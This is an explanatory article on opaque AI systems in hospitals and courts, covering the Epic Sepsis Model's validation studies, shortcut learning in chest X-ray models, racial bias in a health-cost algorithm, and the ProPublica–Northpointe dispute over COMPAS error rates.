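# Black-box AI in medicine and the courts: errors, accountability and the limits of explaining afterwards

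## What makes a clinical or court AI system a black box?

Hospitals and courts now act on the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that no one present can fully explain. In hospitals, software estimates which patients will soon deteriorate and marks suspicious areas on scans. In courts, risk assessment instruments score a defendant's chance of reoffending or missing a hearing, and forensic programs weigh DNA evidence. Such a system is a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Opacity is the wider condition in which the people who use, oversee or are affected by a system cannot find out why it gave an output. Opacity can hide errors and bias, and it is hard to contest a decision when nobody can give the reasons for it.

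The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record vendor Epic Systems, scores a hospital patient's record from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and sets off an alert when the score is high enough. Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals used the model's second version, according to Epic's own count, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

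A nurse who receives a sepsis alert sees the score and the patient's chart, and the hospital's data staff know more about why the alert went off. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work was divided at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Epic, the model's developer, fixed the design, inputs and training settings, while local staff matched the inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 hospital visits. Epic offers full details of how it developed the model to its customers, who do not include patients. Even an engineer with all of this information would have to add up the results of many decision trees to explain one alert.

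US courts use scores from COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. The calculation needs more than 130 factors, but it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Many judges may not know this, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The vendor might well be able to explain a defendant's score, but the judge and the defendant cannot because the formula is proprietary.

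### Models, parameters and scores

In this field, a model is a formula that turns facts about a case into an output, often a score that ranks cases from low risk to high. In a trained model, a computer has set the numbers in the formula, called parameters, by searching for values that fit many past cases.

An invented sepsis model with three parameters shows the idea:

z = −5 + 0.03 × (age in years) + 1.5 × (1 if blood pressure is low, otherwise 0)

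risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts any value of z into a number between 0 and 1. For a 70-year-old with low blood pressure, z is −1.4 and the risk is about 20%. With normal blood pressure, z is −2.9 and the risk is about 5%, so anyone with a calculator can work out how much the low blood pressure raised the risk.

This form is called logistic regression, and the first Epic model, from 2018, was a larger model of a similar kind. The 2022 version uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small yes-or-no flowcharts built one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. The model adds up their results. Deep neural networks, the usual design for reading images, pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic with millions of parameters, which is far too much arithmetic for a person to follow.

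### Three sources of opacity, three remedies

Many later writers start from a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates the three sources of opacity she identified: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of machine learning at scale. She separated them because each calls for a different remedy. Version 1 of the Epic model, for example, was a proprietary regression that experts could have read if it had been published. Version 2 is also proprietary, but publishing it would help outsiders much less.

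The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, unless there is a good reason to withhold. The usual reason is trade secrecy, but the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that it is a weak one for many systems that public bodies buy. If an agency commissions a custom system, the contract price already covers the cost of invention. They accept that vendors have a stronger claim for ready-made products. This exception is wide in the courts because one vendor's instrument can serve many jurisdictions, but even there they favour limited or staged disclosure over none. They add that outsiders can rarely work out how such a system operates, because its results are spread across thousands of people who each see only one.

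Disclosure need not mean source code. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, discusses nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to forecast how long older patients would need care after a hospital stay. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the coverage denials that patients appealed ended in reversal, yet fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The company could have published both figures without revealing a line of code. (They do not show that nine in ten of *all* denials were wrong, since patients with strong cases were probably likelier to appeal. They do show that somebody should have looked.)

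When people lack the expertise to understand a system, they need an interpreter, such as a statistician on the hospital's committee or an expert witness for the defence. This kind of opacity depends on the observer, so the same risk score can be clear to its developer and opaque to everyone in the courtroom. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats all opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and calls it "shallow" if the institution could find out the reasons but the affected person does not receive them.

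Complexity is harder to address, because a defence lawyer who receives a file of a million parameters is hardly better off than before. A simpler model would help, as would external tests of how the complex one behaves. Cofone and Strandburg stress that whoever chooses the model also chooses how much complexity everyone else has to deal with, and that even a very complex model's objective, training data and error rates can be disclosed. The number of systems can also overwhelm reviewers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has more than 1,250 devices to oversee. Sorting them by priority lets the agency cope with the volume, but some devices still get less scrutiny than others.

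Complexity can make a model opaque in two ways. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) applies to medicine a distinction from the philosophy of machine learning between inference opacity and training opacity. A model has inference opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. This comes from the model's size, since people cannot hold millions of parameters in mind. A model has training opacity if experts cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. This arises because learning is sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even to the order in which the computer receives the examples, so nobody can predict the finished model from the data alone. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes much the same distinction, using the terms "prediction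 opacity" and "learning opacity", and observes that the sources of learning opacity still lack a thorough analysis.

The distinction between inference and training matters because people ask about both. A defendant who wants to know why a score came out high is asking about inference. If a hospital's alert starts to behave differently after retraining, explaining a single alert won't show why. The hospital needs training records that show which data went in and what changed.

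### Sorting the systems in use

Most real systems combine several sources of opacity, in different proportions.

| System | Typical design | Main sources of opacity | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier for scans or skin photographs | Deep neural network | Complexity | Outside testing; a model with a more readable structure |
| Health-record risk score | Regression or boosted trees | Secrecy; complexity in newer versions | Published error rates; local testing |
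| Court risk instrument | Formula over a questionnaire and criminal record | Secrecy; lack of expertise | Disclosure to the defence; expert witnesses |
| Forensic software, such as programs for mixed DNA samples | Statistical rules that people wrote | Secrecy; lack of expertise | Independent review of the code |
| Large language model | Very large neural network from an outside company | All three | Testing on the actual task; records from the provider |

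*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems more finely, by technique. Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still read those rules. Black-box systems learn rules that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect. General-purpose systems, such as large language models (which produce text and learn from vast amounts of it), are black boxes that a provider trains broadly and others then adapt. Agentic systems carry out sequences of actions, so there may be no single output to explain.

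The typology is useful, but it classifies systems by design and ignores ownership. A regression counts as glass-box even if the vendor withholds its weights and outsiders cannot inspect it. Rystrøm and colleagues note that even hand-written rules can exceed what a person can grasp when thousands of them interact. This warning applies well to forensic software.

A hospital or court that uses a large language model usually did not train it, cannot inspect its training data, and may be tempted to rely on the provider's general test results instead of its own. The model will also produce a fluent explanation on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees that this explanation reflects the real basis of the output.

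### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

The three-parameter sepsis formula is an interpretable model because its form is simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation. Rudin defines interpretability through constraints on a model's form and declines to give one definition for all purposes, because what a radiologist can follow differs from what a judge can. Size also matters, since a regression with thousands of variables is as hard to understand as many black boxes.

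A post-hoc explanation describes what seems to have driven a black-box model's result, but the model itself stays opaque. The explanation comes from a separate method, which usually works from the model's record of inputs and outputs. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, while LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input influenced a prediction. A clinician using an interpretable model can read the calculation itself, whereas a post-hoc explanation offers an approximation, so the clinician has to ask about its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes.

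### Counting the errors

People can measure how often a system goes wrong without understanding how it works. The counts below are for a hypothetical 10,000 hospital visits, based on the rates that Wong and colleagues found for the second Epic model at the University of Michigan, with the alert threshold set low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
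| Alert | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| No alert | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags (246 of 410, or 60%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag (7,960 of 9,590, or 83%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it wrongly flags (1,630 of 9,590, or 17%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition (246 of 1,876, or 13%).

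The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false. Only 17% of patients without sepsis set off an alert, yet 87% of alerts are false, because far more patients don't have sepsis than do. If sepsis were rarer, at 1% of visits, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 3%. The value also depends on what is counted. When Wong and colleagues judged each 15-minute score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the positive predictive value at Michigan was 2%.

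Calibration, a different property, means that a given score corresponds to the same observed frequency of the outcome, overall or within each group of people. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 from the Epic model at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% risk, though a patient might reasonably read it that way. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false positives there was 9, and about 11% of the patients who reached it had sepsis. Scores also don't carry over from one hospital to the next. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have had to set its alert at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a patient who scored 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

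All these measures apply equally to a defendant's score, with rearrest in place of sepsis. They are harder to obtain there.

### Checking a diagnosis and justifying a ruling

Wong and colleagues could fill in every cell of such a table because the hospital record later showed who had developed sepsis. In medicine, a biopsy, a culture or the course of the illness often shows later whether a prediction was right, even if no one understands how the model reached it.

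The result of this check depends on how sepsis is defined. In the same 198,494 hospital visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under one standard definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under a third. The definition with the highest count infers infection partly from clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders could make the patient more likely to be counted as a case. Mass General Brigham avoided this by running the model with its scores hidden from clinicians. A hospital can do this for a few months and then compare the scores with which patients developed sepsis.

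Müller argues that people who ask "why?" about a decision want reasons that justify it, not only a causal story, and that this demand is strictest in legal decisions and safety-critical work, where formal rules specify it. Doctors also have to justify their choices, but they can often point to a test result. A judge owes the defendant reasons that bear on that defendant. A good record across thousands of other people may justify consulting the instrument, but it does not provide those reasons.

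Court records also reveal only one kind of scoring error. If a judge releases a defendant with a low score and the police arrest that person again, the record shows the error. But if a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, nobody learns what that person would have done if free, so a needless detention looks the same on file as a justified one.

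## How do errors and bias go unnoticed in opaque diagnostic systems?

Hospitals relied on some faulty diagnostic systems for years before anyone published the faults, although such systems should be easier to catch than faulty court scores because hospital records usually show eventually who was ill. Developers had often tested these systems and got good results, but the tests were misleading because the test data shared the oddities of the training data or because the tests measured the wrong outcome.

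Most of the studies below report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, and it depends heavily on which patients are included.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

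Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

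About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, one of the two training hospitals, were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the other, the NIH, so the hospital was a strong clue to the label. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no other information, gives an AUC of 0.861. By the study's figures, about 73% of all possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient combine a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient, and this ranking gets all of those right. Within each hospital, where the clue doesn't help, the same network's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

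When the team trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. It used the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but hardly needed it. In a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Shortcut learning occurs when a model comes to rely on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't part of the disease. Training keeps whatever parameter changes improve the predictions, so if the hospital predicts pneumonia, training keeps changes that make the model respond to the hospital. New test images from the same hospitals contain the same clue, which raises the test score too, so the fault shows up only on images where the clue is missing.

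Zech and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
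| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. A developer who saw only the home results would have chosen the network in the top row, which did worst in Indiana. (The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the gap in the top row is far too large to be chance.)

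Opacity helped to hide this error. The network had almost seven million parameters, so nobody could spot the shortcut by reading them. Researchers had once read a simpler pneumonia model and seen that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk. But the error here came from how the team had pooled the data, and people could have found some of the clues without access to the model. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without a mistake. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The team noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

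During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups announced systems for detecting the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built such a system in the usual way. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 negative images were NIH X-rays taken before the pandemic. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore also separated positive from negative images. When tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the network lost half of its predictive performance.

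The size of the model probably did not cause the drop in performance, because simpler models did no better, including a logistic regression fitted to features that a network had extracted from the images. Performance also did not improve when Spanish patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 on their X-rays.

The team used saliency maps to find out what the network was using. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. To test the markers, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predictions shifted in the expected direction, and by more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

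DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explanation methods. Their argument is good, because external validation can miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, so if men were more likely to test positive in both the training and external data, the network would score better on an external test by identifying men. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model that detects tubes would score well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in the emergency room. In the COVID-19 study, however, the external test on Spanish images first revealed the problem, and the highlighted regions became convincing evidence only after the team altered them and saw the predictions change.

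Shortcut learning is still a problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists it as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable imaging models, and cautions that more data does not necessarily help. As a remedy, it offers software that checks and standardises a collection of X-rays and picks out images for people to look at before anyone trains a model on them.

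### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, appeared in June 2021. It covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic's internal documents and other results it had reported gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The same article reports that the model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83% at the hospital's chosen threshold.

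For every 1,000 admissions, those rates work out as follows:

patients with sepsis = 1,000 × 6.6% = 66

true alarms = 66 × 33% ≈ 22

missed cases = 66 − 22 = 44

false alarms = 934 × (100% − 83%) ≈ 159

Staff would have to assess 181 flagged patients to find 22 with sepsis, while another 44 with sepsis set off no alarm. Clinicians had already begun to treat most of the 22. Over the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, which is about 5 per 1,000 admissions and roughly one in 38 flagged patients.

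Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes alone. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

A more serious problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotics, as Wong and colleagues note. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order comes too late to be a warning, and a test that includes it partly measures the doctor's own suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) summarises a second Michigan study, which measured how much this matters in 77,000 adult patients. When the researchers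 counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In the outside tests that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures may well have been accurate for the hospitals that produced them, but another hospital could not tell how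 well the model would work there without testing it on its own patients.

Epic rejected the charge of secrecy. It told Fierce Healthcare that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs, and that customers could look up accuracy figures. It added that Michigan had set a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of the cases, would have missed more.

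Epic has a point about secrecy, and it makes the episode more worrying. The model was a regression, simple enough to inspect, and staff at hundreds of hospitals could have seen that antibiotics were among its inputs. Still, about three years passed before an independent team published a test of it. The Michigan researchers complained that reports on the performance of such models were confidential and had not been peer reviewed. Secrecy towards outsiders delayed the discovery, but customers also contributed, because they could have examined the model and apparently did not, or did not publish what they saw.

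### The sepsis model since 2022

Epic's second version, the boosted-tree model of 2022, uses a different definition of sepsis. This definition, an international consensus called Sepsis-3, requires both signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. A company spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that it did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

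Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. They also repeated the test that the first version had done badly on, counting only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to detect sepsis). The new model's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is a real improvement, and it suggests that the new model does more than reflect what doctors already suspected.

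False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan's 13% is hardly better than the 12% in the 2021 test, although the new model caught a larger share of cases and the two studies defined sepsis differently. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there. Clinicians also saw the alerts, which may have inflated the results, though the recorded rate of sepsis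 did not change after the hospitals switched models.

The four health systems, and Mass General Brigham separately, tested the new boosted-tree model the same way Michigan had tested the old one, by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes. The editorial published with the 2021 test had warned that more complex tools might put up "insurmountable barriers" to local testing, but the boosted trees have not done so.

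However, healthcare organisations may keep using a product after its faults are published. According to Epic, more than 100 still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results. Opacity cannot explain this delay, because anyone who chose a sepsis model in those years could read the results.

### Costs in place of illness

Comparing a system's output with records reveals errors only if the records measure the right thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered everyone above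 the 55th.

The programme was for people with the greatest health needs. Because need is hard to measure and insurance claims record costs precisely, the developer trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. This is generally sensible because sicker people cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

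The bias follows from there without any further mistake. If two patients are equally ill and the model correctly predicts that one will cost less, that patient gets the lower score. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same score, even though the model did not use race as an input. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

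The usual check would have found nothing wrong, because the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, and it too judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. An independent test that uses the developer's target cannot detect problems caused by the choice of that target.

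The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with the diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model was trained to predict.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illness in the top 3% |
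|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing what the model was trained to predict nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores and made its cost predictions modestly less accurate. The study's best-known figure, 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. None of the three retrained models came close to that, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the bias than as a forecast of what a new model would do.

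Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, its staff repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The two groups then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost. At equal scores, the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients fell by 84%.

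Complexity played almost no part in this case. A complete and accurate explanation of any single score would have listed reasonable grounds for expecting high costs, such as past bills and diagnoses, so a doctor who read it would have had little reason to object. The researchers needed to know the model's objective and have health records to compare with the scores. They had both, which they describe as a rare opportunity, because companies usually keep such algorithms to themselves and outsiders can show a disparity but only guess at its cause.

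Some information stayed secret even after the bias was discovered. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the published study named neither the algorithm nor its developer, and that eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment on the results. Patients who read about the bias in the news could not learn from the study whether this algorithm had scored them.

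### Race in medical images

Removing race from the inputs did not keep bias out of the cost model, and removing it from images may not even be possible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can see a patient's race in such an image.

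The team tried to find out how the networks predicted race, and largely failed. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses alone with 0.61 at best. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. The networks usually predicted race almost as well from one-ninth of an image as from the whole. The team also filtered X-rays until its radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays, and networks trained on these images still predicted race well. Saliency maps did not explain the predictions either, since covering the regions they highlighted made the predictions worse but left the AUC at 0.67 or above.

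This is the clearest case of opacity caused by complexity itself, because the researchers had built the networks and had full access to them but still could not identify the feature. A developer who wants a "colour-blind" model therefore cannot delete the information, because nobody can locate it.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so the study does not show that diagnostic models use this information. They acknowledge that they found no new disparities in diagnosis, and they rely on earlier work for the link to harm, including a study in which X-ray models wrongly classed Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men. Their experiments do not establish their claim that models "appear to make use of" race to produce different outcomes.

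Their result may not hold for every kind of image, either. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports a similar attempt with ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex well, even at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and carried over poorly to other institutions. They seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples of patients.

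Gichoya and colleagues recommend that developers measure a model's performance separately by race, sex and age, which requires hospitals to record those facts alongside the images. This kind of audit works on any model, even an opaque one. Wong and colleagues audited the second Epic model this way at all four health systems. The model's accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they saw no sign that it worked unusually well or badly for any age group, sex, race or ethnicity.

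That is only partly reassuring, because the study counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered both a culture and antibiotics. This leaves out anyone whose sepsis they never treated. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group of patients, the audit would count the missed patients as free of sepsis and the model's low scores for them as correct. The cost model had the same weakness, since it also measured illness by the care people had received.

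## What did the dispute over COMPAS show about error and bias in court risk scores?

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that Northpointe, now Equivant, developed in 1998. By 2018 it had scored more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe replied that its scores were equally predictive for Black and White defendants. Both sides' figures were roughly right, and the two claims are compatible for a mathematical reason that applies whether the scoring method is public or secret.

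### What goes into a COMPAS score

The scores draw on answers to 137 questions, some given by defendants after arrest and the rest taken from criminal records. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a scholarly introduction to such tools, gives two examples: whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software produces scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

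Northpointe has published the outline of its formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the version for violent crime, which has this form:

violence score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each of the last three terms combines several answers. Northpointe discloses which questions feed into each term, but not how it combines the answers, and it keeps the weights (the w's) secret. So COMPAS is opaque mainly because of secrecy. It is simpler than the boosted trees in the second Epic sepsis model, and a defence lawyer who had the weights could, given time, work out a client's score on paper.

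Courts use the scores for bail, sentencing and parole. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed sentencing judges to consider them if the scores came with written warnings. Broward County in Florida, where ProPublica got its data, uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people with pretrial scores and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a medium or high score as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. This table shows the results for the Black and White defendants among the 7,214 people they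 could follow for long enough.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because its error rates differed by race. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a medium or high score (a false positive). Among those who were rearrested, White defendants were far more likely to have a low score (a false negative).

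Northpointe pointed instead to the positive predictive value, the chance that a flagged defendant will be arrested again, which is about 60% for either race. Other critics of ProPublica argued that the right test was calibration, which COMPAS also roughly passes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both properties on the same data.

The two sides were answering different questions. One was how likely a defendant who will not reoffend is to be wrongly flagged (the false positive rate), which matters to that defendant. The other was how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend (the positive predictive value), which a judge needs to know when deciding how far to trust the flag.

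Neither side's figures make COMPAS look very accurate. ProPublica found that the risk category ranked two random defendants correctly about 64% of the time. This measure is close to the AUC, so COMPAS did about as well as the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan. Northpointe reported 68% in its own study, which also mentions 70% as a rule of thumb for satisfactory accuracy.

ProPublica's data had faults too. In a sample of 400 cases, the journalists found that 3.75% of the matches between scores and criminal records were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows a larger mistake. The two-year data included reoffenders whom a consistent cut-off date would have excluded, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this hardly changes the false positive rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains. But if the error rates stay the same,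 the correction lowers the overall positive predictive value, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, from 61% to about 52%.

ProPublica's figures compare pretrial scores with later arrests, not with what judges or parole boards decided, so they cannot support some later claims about the effects of these errors. For example, *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article, states that the errors led to more White reoffenders receiving lighter sentences or parole.

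### Why both claims can be true

Chouldechova showed that the disputed measures are tied together. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend, and let FNR stand for the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The number of reoffenders whom it flags is then:

true alarms = N × p × (1 − FNR)

If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 60%, there are 40 false alarms for every 60 true ones. In general:

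false alarms = true alarms × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false alarms divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is N × (1 − p). N cancels out, and the result is:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but reoffend at different rates, only p differs on the right-hand side, so their false positive rates cannot be equal. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35%.

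| | 50% reoffend | 40% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 325 | 260 |
| False alarms | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The group on the right has fewer reoffenders to flag, so it can have only 173 false alarms for flags to be equally reliable in both groups. It also has more people who do not reoffend, so each of them is less likely to be falsely flagged.

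In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again. With rates that far apart, no formula could have given Northpointe both equally reliable high-risk flags and equal error rates for the two groups.

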